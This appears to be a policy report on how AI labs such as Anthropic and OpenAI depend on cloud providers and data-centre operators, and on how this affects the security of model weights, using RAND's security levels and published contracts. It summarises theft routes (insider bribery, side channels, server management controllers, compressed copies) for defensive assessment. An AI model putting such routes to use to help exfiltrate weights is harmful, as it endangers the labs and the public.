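# How standalone AI labs depend on cloud providers for infrastructure and the security of model weights

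## Background: model weights, rented data centres and security levels

OpenAI, Anthropic and a number of smaller companies develop and run AI models mostly on computers they rent from other companies. These suppliers build the data centres, install the machines, hire the guards and control physical access to the machines. The labs remain responsible for their models but depend on their suppliers for much of the models' protection. This dependence matters most for the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer.

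### What model weights are

A large language model consists of an architecture, which defines its structure, and weights, a very long list of numbers that fill in that structure. During training, the developer's computers feed the model text, measure how far off its predictions are, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat the process until the predictions are good.

The standard reference on protecting model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), from an American non-profit research organisation. It singles out the weights because they combine the computing, data and improvements in method that make a model expensive. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids these expenses, which a rival developing an equivalent model legitimately would have to pay again. The thief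 needs only the model's architecture and computing to run it, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is hard to keep secret because many employees need to know it, an engineer can memorise it, and someone may be able to infer it from the weights. The developer's monitoring and account bans don't cover a stolen copy, because they operate only on the developer's servers.

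A thief may not need a full copy of a model's weights. Models still perform decently when each weight takes up only 4 bits, so a thief can take a less precise and much smaller file than the original. RAND also warns that part of some models, perhaps a quarter of the weights, might provide dangerous capabilities. Frontier models run to terabytes, which helps the defender because moving that much data takes time and can set off alarms. A leak cannot be undone, however, and RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. When a developer publishes its weights on purpose, guarding particular copies has no further value, so what follows covers only models whose weights the developer intends to keep private.

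### Why the weights must be on the chips

Encryption protects model weights when they are stored or sent over a network, but does not by itself protect them while they are in use. To answer a question, a data centre loads the weights into the memory of its AI chips, which multiply the user's input by them, layer after layer. During training, the chips also update the weights at every step. The chips ordinarily need the weights unencrypted for both tasks.

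*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from a cross-industry task force, lists the work that requires direct access to the weights: training, inference (running the finished model), fine-tuning (training it further) and research on the model's internal workings. It notes that data is unencrypted in a chip's computing cores and memory during computation, and it calls for tamper protection in both places. Some current chips can isolate their memory from the rest of the machine, but according to the draft, the threat models for commercial products exclude physical attacks.

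A lab therefore has to keep a copy of the weights wherever it runs the model, in the same place as the people who maintain the machines. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops, and expected labs to confine them increasingly to data centres. For a lab that rents its data centres, this shift would remove a weakness in its own offices but make the weights depend more on security at a site owned by another company.

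### Who owns the machines

This report refers to four types of company. A standalone lab, such as Anthropic, develops frontier models and rents most of its computing. An integrated developer, such as Google, develops frontier models and owns and runs the data centres they use. A cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out all kinds of computing to a full range of customers. A specialist AI cloud, such as CoreWeave, is a newer type of business that mainly rents out AI chips. The trade press also calls these firms "neoclouds".

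Several of the largest companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, run cloud businesses and also build their own models. Microsoft and Amazon rent computing to labs, so a lab's cloud provider may also be its competitor.

SpaceX is the hardest company to classify because it owns both frontier models and large data centres. This followed its merger with xAI, the developer of the Grok models, which Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, dates to February 2026. At the start of May, SpaceX announced a deal to supply Anthropic with capacity from its Colossus 1 site. Anthropic was short of capacity and had been restricting its subscribers at peak hours. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that SpaceX rented out the site because it had run into delays in passing data and mismatches between chips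 when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. The rent was $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year.

SpaceX's computing rental business then grew. By late November, renting to Anthropic and Google brought in more than half of SpaceX's income, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* adds that SpaceX held talks over the summer about leasing capacity to Microsoft. Google, the standard example of an integrated developer, therefore also rents computing from another company, and Microsoft has at least considered doing so.

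These labels are still useful for comparing business models, but they are a poor guide to where a given set of weights is safe, because the same company can be the landlord at one site and the tenant at another. Judging protection requires knowing who controls the building at each site, who runs the machines and whose weights are on them. At Colossus 1, for example, the building belongs to a company that develops a rival model.

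### RAND's attackers and security levels

A claim that a system is secure means little unless it specifies the attacker. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including senior security staff at frontier AI companies and government national security personnel, and sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation. They defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class.

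| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of one operation | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
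| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year, with state resources | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, with access built up over decades | $1 billion |

SL3 covers insiders as well as groups such as crime syndicates. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and skill than a syndicate but starts with access to the systems. RAND put them in one class because defending against either costs roughly the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

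The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 must also meet SL1 and SL2. RAND recommends security measures for each level, and several apply directly to renting data centres. At SL1, it says that organisations gain a good deal of protection just by using a modern cloud provider. At SL2, it recommends guarded data centres that admit only authorised people, and says that storage with a standard cloud provider meets this requirement.

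Ordinary cloud service starts to fall short at SL3. The weights must sit on machines that the lab does not share with other organisations, and on a cloud network reserved for sensitive data. RAND's example is AWS GovCloud, which is separate from standard AWS. Guards should come from the lab itself or a high-end security firm, not from the building's owner. No third-party service may have access to the weights, and any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must have security to match the lab's. This last rule covers cloud providers, so a lab cannot reach SL3 unless its provider's security is as strong as its own.

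At SL4, RAND asks for at least a separate room for the lab's hardware and physical limits on how fast data can leave. It suspects that standard cloud service cannot meet the isolation requirements, though "a more boutique service" might. RAND judged that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. The task force behind the draft standard wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and argues that work on facilities and chips has to start years ahead.

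RAND describes the lists as a tool for calibration, not a standard or a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over the details of SL3, and disagreed sharply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A lab's claim to have reached SL4 or SL5 is therefore much less certain than a claim to have reached SL2, even if the lab is right about its own defences.

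*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting research know-how, still uses this scale. It keeps the five attacker classes but renames the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", to distinguish them from a new set of levels for know-how. A company may reasonably aim for different levels on the two scales, so readers need to check which one a bare "SL3" refers to in a recent document. In this report, it always refers to weights.

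### Which attacks fall on the owner of the building

RAND lists 38 distinct ways to get at model weights and groups them into nine broad categories by method or target. In most cases, one undefended route is enough to compromise an organisation. The categories are not based on who owns the data centre, but most can be assigned to the lab or the cloud provider according to who controls the thing under attack.

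The data centre's owner is mainly responsible for preventing unauthorised physical access. RAND's examples range from an impostor talking his way past reception to an armed break-in and a military takeover, and include a Chicago data facility that thieves broke into four times in two years. A tenant can encrypt its disks, but RAND warns that encryption alone does not stop someone who can reach the machine, since that person can plant a device and wait for a legitimate user to unlock the data. The owner also has most of the responsibility for guarding against unusual routes into data and networks, such as tapped cables and side-channel attacks, in which a spy infers secrets from a machine's power use, heat or radio emissions. The owner controls exposure to these attacks because it lays the cables and decides which customers are placed next to each other.

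Both parties are exposed to supply chain attacks. The owner buys the servers, firmware and air conditioning (thieves reached the payment data of the retailer Target through its ventilation system), while the lab chooses the software libraries its code relies on. The provider is also part of the lab's supply chain. RAND cites ChaosDB, a weakness in Microsoft's Azure cloud that allowed remote takeover of customers' accounts.

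The same division applies to the attacks that RAND groups under human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion and planting a recruit. The experts gave a crime syndicate or an insider a 60 to 80 percent chance of succeeding with bribery against an average technology company with only basic defences, and the most capable states a chance above 80 percent. These figures are rough averages of opinion, and they cover only one step towards stealing the weights. Still, they apply to any employer with access, and a lab that rents has to worry about the provider's staff as well as its own, but it vets only its own.

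Software attacks include running unauthorised code and undermining the access control system. The cloud provider is responsible for preventing these attacks in the firmware, the host software and the cloud's own login services, and the lab is responsible for everything it installs on top. LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics chips disclosed in January 2024, let one program read data that another had left in the chip's memory, possibly including weights. Because of such flaws, it is important for labs not to share machines with other customers.

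The lab is mostly responsible for defending against the remaining kinds of attack. It has to protect its employees' passwords and keys, and avoid mistakes such as a wrong setting or a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure server. RAND cites a public catalogue of security incidents among AWS customers that includes dozens of cases of improper access to cloud data, many caused by customers' misconfiguration. AI-specific attacks include reconstructing or imitating a model by sending it many questions. These attacks come through the lab's own product, so guards at the data centre can't stop them.

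### Safety and spending

RAND's security measures suggest that renting data centres can make model weights either safer or less safe. A small lab that signs with a large provider immediately gets guarded buildings and mature infrastructure, and at the lower security levels it would probably be less secure on its own. At the higher levels, the provider's staff, other customers and standard ways of working become risks the lab has to defend against. Whether renting improves security may therefore depend on the attacker, the site and the contract.

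The other question is whether anyone can fairly compare a lab's security budget with that of a firm that owns its data centres. For SL3, RAND suggests a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5 percent of headcount if that is larger, and for SL4, about 100 people. An outsider could in principle count such a team. But the rent a lab pays also covers guards, hardened hardware and network defence, and this embedded security cost does not appear under "security" in the lab's accounts. Google pays for the same things directly and spreads the cost over many products besides its AI models. Even if two totals covered the same things, they would need careful interpretation, since RAND stresses that extra investment against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

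## Listing where a lab's weights are held and who runs each site

To judge how well a lab's weights are protected, an assessor first needs a list of where they are held. Outsiders have to piece this list together from contracts, stock market filings, landlords' announcements and product documentation. The list will have gaps, which should be marked so that the assessor knows what to ask the lab.

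### What to record for each site

For each site, the list needs to give at least the owner, the operator, the type of chip, what the lab uses the site for, and whether a full set of weights is held there.

A site's owner and operator are often different companies. One firm may own the building, a second may run it and a third may own the chips inside. If different companies run the building and the machines, the list should name both, since both have staff who can reach the hardware.

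The chip type matters because chips differ in the protection they offer. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic uses four chip families: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD. The chip type is only weak evidence of who runs a site. A financing company has bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, so a TPU may be in a building that Google does not run.

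A site's use determines which weights it holds. A training site holds a working copy and saved snapshots of a model that the lab may not have released. A site that serves customers holds many copies of a finished model, and a research site may hold experimental variants. A site's use can also change quickly. Anthropic has built software that assigns work to different chips across its cloud providers, so a site that only serves customers this month may do something else next month.

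The last entry can be "unknown". A compressed copy should count as a full set of weights. It also helps to record the date, the evidence, and whether the site is running, under construction or only under contract.

### Contracts, sites and copies

A lab can have very different numbers of contracts, sites and copies of its weights. A contract commits the lab to buy computing, often without naming the buildings that will supply it. A site is a physical place with guards and an operator. A copy is one set of weights, held in storage or in the memory of a group of chips.

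In an invented example, a lab signs one contract with a cloud provider for three sites, one of which has not been built yet. The second site trains a model and holds one working copy of its weights and 20 saved snapshots. The third serves customers with 4,000 chips. Each running copy of the model needs 16 chips, so the chips hold 250 copies, and the site's storage holds one more. The contract therefore covers 272 copies across two running sites.

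A single site can also depend on separate contracts for the building, its operation and the chips. For a security assessment, the most useful unit is the combination of site and operator. Listing each copy of the weights separately would add little, because copies behind the same guards and under the same administrators share most of their weaknesses.

### Anthropic's contracts with cloud providers

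Anthropic is the easiest standalone lab to examine because it went public in November 2026. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1* (Anthropic, 2026), on October 26 and an amended version on November 2. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the amended version, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

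Three large clouds account for about 31 percent of the total. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives the minimum that Anthropic owes each of them, whether or not it uses the capacity:

- Google: at least $121.3 billion from April 2026 to July 2033
- Amazon: at least $110.0 billion from May 2026 to April 2036
- Microsoft: at least $44.9 billion from November 2026 to June 2033

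These numbers go out of date quickly. Google's minimum was $114.5 billion in the version filed a week earlier. The Microsoft deal was worth $30 billion when the companies announced it in November 2025, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

Press reports also give different totals for Anthropic's computing commitments. A confidential draft of the prospectus mentioned at least $518 billion with six partners, according to the Reuters story in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Forlini calculated $542 billion to $567 billion from the October version, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gave a total of as much as $750 billion, including chip leases. The totals differ partly because the commitments grew and partly because each total covers different things. The list of minimum commitments leaves out another $125 billion to $150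 billion of TPU computing that Anthropic expects to use between 2028 and 2031. None of these totals shows how many buildings hold the weights of Claude, Anthropic's model.

Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that its relationship with the three cloud providers is "multifaceted and complex". The providers supply Anthropic, invest in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warned investors that the providers could put their own computing needs first, and that what they learn about its business and computing requirements could inform their competitive strategies. The warning concerns commercial information, not stolen weights, but it shows that Anthropic regards its cloud providers as rivals with inside knowledge of its business.

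### SpaceX and the contracts that are hard to find

Anthropic initially agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for the use of two groups of machines, Colossus and Colossus II. Either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a July 2026 financial newsletter from Cape Fear Advisors, attributes these terms to SpaceX's prospectus.

The arrangement has since grown. Forlini reports a series of deals between May and October worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes two agreements costing about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either party can give 90 days' notice on one from January 2027 and on the other from March 2027, so Anthropic could leave both by the end of May 2027. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop SpaceX before its other suppliers, because SpaceX is expensive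 and Anthropic has said it intends to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity.

Ending a contract does not erase the weights in the supplier's storage, so the lab should keep the site on its list until it has evidence that every copy there has been deleted.

Other suppliers are harder to find. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared a later version of Anthropic's prospectus with that year's filings by its suppliers, investors and hosts. It found 18 relationships, only four of which were named by both sides. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, disclosed a commitment from Anthropic of about $11.6 billion over seven years, but Anthropic's prospectus does not mention Akamai. The CoreWeave deal, reportedly worth about $6.8 billion, appears only in CoreWeave's press releases and a presentation to investors, not in either company's filings.

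According to the newsletter, suppliers tend to name Anthropic when the contract is large relative to their own revenue. Akamai's contract is worth about 39 percent of its revenue a year. Google's is worth about 4 percent of its parent company's, and the parent refers only to "a private company". Searching suppliers' filings therefore works well for finding small suppliers but poorly for finding very large ones. Amazon, however, names Anthropic even though the contract is worth only about 1.5 percent of its revenue.

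### "Own" data centres that other companies run

Anthropic is also setting up dedicated facilities under the name Anthropic Direct. Partners secure the land, power and buildings and handle the day-to-day management of the data centres, while Anthropic leases what it needs. Forlini describes this as Anthropic essentially standing up its own data centres, which could give the wrong impression that its staff will run them.

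The first of these facilities began operating in 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Anthropic named Fluidstack, a specialist AI cloud, as a provider of development and operations services. According to its accounts, Anthropic owns little itself. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while leases that had not yet begun totaled about $321.4 billion at the end of June.

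The chips and the building at such a site can come under separate contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom, a chip company, is providing up to $42 billion through notes that fund Anthropic's chip rent. So one set of weights may depend on a landlord, an operator, a chip lessor and a lender. The lender matters least for the list, and the operator matters most because its staff work around the machines.

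A dedicated building can remove the risk of sharing machines with other customers' workloads, but if an outside firm runs the building, Anthropic still depends on that firm's staff.

TeraWulf, a data centre company, disclosed in July 2026 that a subsidiary had leased Anthropic about 401 megawatts at a campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, for 20 years. TeraWulf expects to deliver the capacity between late 2027 and early 2028, so the campus belongs on the list as a future site that currently holds no weights. Before it opens, an assessor would need to find out who will run the machines.

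### Announced capacity and running capacity

Headlines about Anthropic's computing mostly describe future capacity. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts its capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. Treating the 15 gigawatts under contract as running capacity would overstate the 2026 figure threefold.

The location of much of that capacity is also unknown. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), a study of the emissions from Anthropic's electricity use, could tie only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts to specific sites, leaving 5.4 to 9.1 gigawatts unlocated. The project's map of data centres and power plants is a useful starting point for listing the sites that hold weights, but it was built to track power and does not show which sites those are.

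About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in contracted capacity may never arrive, because it depends on conditions such as the supplier finding finance or premises, or because the contracts can be terminated. The analyst Nick Patience wrote on November 19 that Anthropic can end a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, a specialist AI cloud, because Lambda missed a deadline for securing a lease. Up to $44.6 billion with Nscale, another specialist AI cloud, still depended on financing. Anthropic can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

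Microsoft rents some of its GPU capacity from third parties, and it told investors in October that some of this rented capacity was running late. A lab that buys from Azure could therefore end up with weights in a building whose owner has no contract with the lab. Kahn's statement that the cloud providers own the data centres and GPUs that run Anthropic's models is fair as a general description, but an assessor should ask each provider whether it subcontracts any of the capacity.

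### Copies held for managed model services

A list based only on a lab's computing contracts leaves out managed model services, through which cloud providers offer the lab's models to their own customers. The main ones for Claude are Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic says in a statement republished by its investor GIC that Claude is the first frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds.

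When a company sends Claude a request through Bedrock, Amazon's service runs the model, which requires a copy of the weights on machines that the service controls. According to Amazon's documentation, Amazon keeps a separate account for each model developer in each region that offers Bedrock. Amazon's Bedrock team owns and runs the account, copies the developer's software into it, and gives the developer no access. This keeps customers' requests private from the lab, but it also means that the lab cannot inspect the environment directly and has to rely on Amazon's controls.

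One can therefore estimate where a model's weights are from the cloud regions where it is available. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that because Claude was available in many Google Cloud regions, its weights must be in many Google data centres. It extended the argument to Amazon and Microsoft.

The inference is reasonable for Amazon and Google but weaker for Microsoft. A cloud provider can sell access to a model while passing the requests to servers elsewhere. According to Anthropic's documentation, the preview version of Claude on Foundry ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, and Azure handled access and billing. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft began only in November 2026, about a year after Claude appeared on Foundry. Even for Amazon and Google, the number of regions is not an exact count of sites, because a region usually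 contains several data centres and a provider may forward requests from one region to another.

Anthropic is unlikely to answer such questions publicly. In a reply to the LessWrong post, someone apparently from the company said that cloud environments receive the same protections as its other deployments but that it could not discuss specific partnerships.

The table brings the main entries together as of early December 2026. "Likely" marks an inference from how Anthropic uses a supplier.

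| Supplier or site | Owner and operator | Chips | Use | Full weights present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Amazon | Trainium and others | Training and serving, including Bedrock | Yes |
| Google Cloud | Google | TPUs and others | Serving, including Vertex AI; probably training | Yes |
| Microsoft Azure | Microsoft, with some capacity rented from others | Nvidia GPUs | Serving through Foundry | Likely once capacity is running |
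| Colossus and Colossus II | SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Undisclosed; probably serving | Likely |
| CoreWeave | CoreWeave or its landlords | Probably Nvidia GPUs | Undisclosed | Likely once capacity is running |
| Anthropic Direct, first facility | Landlord; run by a partner on Anthropic's behalf | Leased; type at this site undisclosed | Undisclosed | Likely |
| Hawesville, Kentucky | TeraWulf subsidiary; operator of machines unknown | Unknown | None before late 2027 | No |
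| Lambda, Nscale and Akamai | Varies | Varies | Undisclosed; some capacity not yet secured | Unknown |

### OpenAI

In October 2023, OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models outside OpenAI and Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019, when it invested $1 billion in the lab.

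Microsoft's exclusivity as OpenAI's cloud provider ended in stages. In June 2024 the companies announced that OpenAI would also use Oracle's data centres, as an extension of Azure. In January 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank launched Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, and Microsoft's exclusive right to supply new capacity was reduced to a right of first refusal. In March OpenAI signed a contract with CoreWeave worth up to $11.9 billion, and extensions raised this to $22.4 billion by September. Oracle agreed to supply 4.5 gigawatts of Stargate capacity, reportedly for $300 billion over about five years. In October Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In November OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with AWS.

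Those are the terms as of late 2025. Such figures can change quickly, as Anthropic's have, so it is worth checking for later amendments before using OpenAI's.

In 2025, OpenAI's spending was much more concentrated than its contracts. About 81 percent of its cost of revenue went to Microsoft, as did close to half of its $34 billion in total costs, according to leaked accounts cited by Cape Fear Advisors. Some of that money was probably Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue rather than payment for computing, but the accounts still suggest that Microsoft was by far its largest supplier.

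Microsoft also has a licence to use OpenAI's models in its own products, and it sells access to the models through a managed service on Azure. The October 2025 agreement extended the licence to 2032. The list should record Microsoft as both a licensee and a site operator, because it could still hold copies of the models if OpenAI moved all its own computing elsewhere.

The name Stargate can mislead in the same way as Anthropic Direct, because it suggests that OpenAI runs the sites. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe built the data centre and owns it with financial partners. Oracle leases it, installs the chips and supplies the computing to OpenAI. The entry for Abilene needs to name all three companies. Other Stargate sites need similar entries, though their partners may differ.

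### A smaller lab: Mistral

Mistral, a French lab, has far fewer data centres to list. It publishes the weights of many of its models, and these need no entry. It keeps the weights of others private but lets some business customers run those models on their own machines, which complicates the list. For instance, when it released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025, it advertised that customers could host the model themselves on as few as four GPUs.

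Each of these customers adds a site with its own operator. After the Mistral leak of early 2024, the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. A list based on Mistral's cloud contracts would have missed that customer's site.

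## Dividing security duties between the lab and the cloud provider

After learning who runs each site, an assessor finds out which company performs each security task there. Cloud companies publish a shared responsibility model, which separates the tasks a provider performs for all its customers from those it leaves to them. Large labs also negotiate their own contracts, which override the published model where the two differ.

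### The shared responsibility model

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. In the standard case, the customer rents a virtual machine, a share of a physical computer that behaves like a separate one. AWS looks after the building, the hardware, the host operating system and the virtualisation software that divides up the computer. The customer looks after the guest operating system inside the virtual machine, its applications and data, and its firewall settings.

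The division depends on the service. When customers use Amazon's storage service instead of renting a machine, AWS also runs the operating system and the storage software, but customers still choose the encryption options and decide who may open their files. AWS and its customers each have some of the same duties, such as patching their own systems and training their own employees.

Under Microsoft's published division of duties, Microsoft is always responsible for the physical data centre, network and hosts, and customers for their data, devices and accounts. Google's published division follows the same pattern, but Google also promises to help customers with their part through secure default settings and guidance, an approach it calls "shared fate". CoreWeave divides the work into eight layers. The client is responsible for the customer, application, access and data layers, and CoreWeave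 for the platform, compute, network and physical layers.

Shared responsibility models assign each security duty to whoever controls the relevant layer. This works well for ordinary tasks such as patching, but it makes a lab responsible for weights that someone could reach through layers the lab neither controls nor sees.

### Who does what at each layer

The division of duties depends on which of four arrangements the lab uses:

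- **Virtual machines:** the lab rents shares of computers that the provider divides up with its own software.
- **Whole machines:** the lab rents entire servers, often called "bare metal", and installs its own operating system.
- **A dedicated campus:** the lab leases a site or building for its sole use, usually with an outside company to run it.
- **A managed model service:** the lab supplies its model to a cloud provider, which runs it for the provider's own customers.

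A lab can use several of these arrangements with one supplier. Anthropic is renting up to 5 gigawatts of new AWS capacity to train and run Claude, and will use additional capacity for Claude in Amazon Bedrock. Because one contract may cover several uses of a site, an assessor needs to apply the division of security duties to each use.

The provider or landlord secures the building in every arrangement. AWS lists physical and environmental protection as controls that customers inherit in full, so a lab renting ordinary capacity has little to do with physical security and little power to change it. To meet RAND's SL3 requirement that guards come from the lab or a high-end security firm, the lab would need a special agreement. A lab that is the only tenant of a campus is in a better position to get one.

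The provider also normally buys and disposes of the hardware. Disposal matters because a discarded disk may contain a saved snapshot of a model. If a lab leases chips separately from the building, as Anthropic does from Broadcom according to Rijo, the parties need to agree who wipes the equipment when the lease ends.

The cloud provider lays the network cables and runs the switches, while the lab sets the firewall rules for its own machines.

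Renting whole machines removes the provider's virtualisation software, so less provider software surrounds the weights, but the provider keeps considerable power over the hardware. The provider usually maintains the firmware, the software built into chips and circuit boards that starts before the operating system. Most servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer that lets the operator restart or reinstall the machine remotely. Someone who controls it may be able to bypass the lab's operating system. The provider's technicians still handle repairs.

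In the published models for dividing security duties, the customer's responsibility for access control covers only its own users, such as researchers who log in to a training cluster. The provider decides which of its engineers can administer the hosts and which technicians can enter the building. The lab is usually responsible for encryption keys, though many cloud customers keep them in a key service that the provider runs.

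The managed model service differs most from the other arrangements. In Amazon's published division of security duties, the "customer" is the business that sends requests to Claude through Bedrock. The division doesn't cover the lab, which is a supplier. Amazon protects the running copy of the model, which the lab cannot inspect, so the lab has to rely on the terms under which it supplied the model.

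| Layer | Virtual machines | Whole machines | Dedicated campus | Managed model service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power and guards | Provider | Provider or its landlord | Landlord and site operator | Provider |
| Hardware supply and disposal | Provider | Provider | Owner of the chips, with the operator | Provider |
| Network | Provider runs it; lab sets its own firewall rules | Provider runs it; lab sets its own firewall rules | Operator, often to the lab's design | Provider |
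| Firmware and virtualisation | Provider | Provider for firmware; lab for any virtualisation it adds | Operator or lab, depending on the contract | Provider |
| Operating system | Provider for the host; lab for the guest | Lab | Usually the lab | Provider |
| Identity and access | Each party for its own staff | Each party for its own staff | Lab, landlord and operator, each for its own staff | Provider |
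| Keys | Lab, often through the provider's key service | Lab | Lab | Provider |
| Weights and the code that uses them | Lab | Lab | Lab | Provider for the running copy; lab for the software it delivers |

The first two columns follow the providers' published statements and standard industry practice. The managed service column follows Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, and other services may differ. The campus column is an inference, because the operating terms of sites such as the Anthropic Direct facilities that Forlini describes are not public.

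### What OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave adds

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which the companies' chief executives signed in May 2025, is the best public evidence of how a lab and its provider actually divide security duties. The agreement covers whole machines. CoreWeave filed a redacted copy with the US securities regulator, which includes only the title of the exhibit on security standards. Order forms, which take precedence over the main agreement, may contain stricter terms.

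The agreement makes OpenAI "solely responsible" for securing its environment and data, except to the extent that CoreWeave or a subcontractor causes an incident by breaching the security standards. OpenAI is therefore responsible if an outside attacker gets past defences that met the standards, even if the attacker came in through CoreWeave's systems. CoreWeave promises to comply with the standards but gives no warranty that customer data will be secure.

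CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI requires security standards at least as strict as those CoreWeave applies to its own data and recognised industry standards for similar cloud services, such as SOC 2 and ISO. OpenAI must request any stricter protection as a new feature. CoreWeave has to provide the feature unless it is technically or commercially impracticable, and charges OpenAI its costs plus a margin. A lab aiming for SL3 or SL4 under similar terms would therefore probably have to specify and pay for the extra protection itself.

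Terms vary between customers of the same provider. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, which develops its own models and owns data centres but also rents from CoreWeave, differs from the contract discussed above on access to data, subcontractors and liability.

### Four gaps between the parties

The table assigns responsibility for every layer, but some tasks span several layers, and a lab can't assume its provider performs them to the standard the lab needs. Four gaps matter most for the security of weights, and contract terms can narrow each one.

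**Vetting the provider's staff and contractors.** Each company normally vets its own employees. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave requires the provider's staff to have enough experience and skill, but the published text sets no standard for background checks. A lab could ask for background checks that also cover contractors, a list of the people allowed near its machines, and a rule that nobody works on those machines alone.

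The published contract text restricts what CoreWeave's staff may do with customer data. CoreWeave may not access or share OpenAI's data unless the law or an authority compels it to, and it must first give OpenAI written notice. The Meta contract also lets CoreWeave access data when necessary to provide its services. These terms give the customer a legal claim if CoreWeave breaks them, but they don't physically stop a technician from accessing the data.

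A provider that builds rival models also needs to keep its model developers away from the lab's machines. SpaceX, for example, was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II, one of the sites it rents to Anthropic, according to a passage of its prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). Neither company appears to have published terms that separate the staff who administer Anthropic's machines from those who work on Grok.

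**Detecting misuse by the provider's staff.** The lab can log what happens inside its own operating system, but the provider holds the door records, camera footage and logs of administrative access to the hosts, so it is largely monitoring itself. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic is unlikely to have camera access, or direct access to tamper-proof records of who had physical access to the machines that run Claude. This is an outsider's inference, but it suggests that labs should ask for live copies of those records, the right to inspect sites without notice, and the right to test the provider's defences.

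OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave lets it test CoreWeave's systems for weaknesses, including by trying to break in. OpenAI must give CoreWeave the results, most of which then count as CoreWeave's confidential information, so OpenAI cannot publish them. CoreWeave must also monitor its facilities for unauthorised entry and supply information about its security standards on request. The published text of the contract gives OpenAI no general right to inspect the buildings.

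Under their contract, OpenAI must tell CoreWeave about an incident affecting CoreWeave's systems within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. CoreWeave must tell OpenAI without undue delay, but the exact deadline is redacted in the filing. The definition of an incident helps OpenAI because it covers unauthorised access to a subcontractor's facility associated with OpenAI's confidential information, even if nobody can show that data was taken. Even a short deadline is of little use if the provider doesn't notice the breach, because the deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of it.

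CoreWeave's contract with Meta requires it to report incidents immediately and sets a maximum time limit, which is also redacted. CoreWeave generally may not make statements about an incident to third parties without Meta's approval. Such a clause protects the customer's reputation, but it could delay a warning to other tenants of the same site. A lab should therefore ask to be told about any serious incident at a site that holds its weights, even if the attacker was targeting another tenant.

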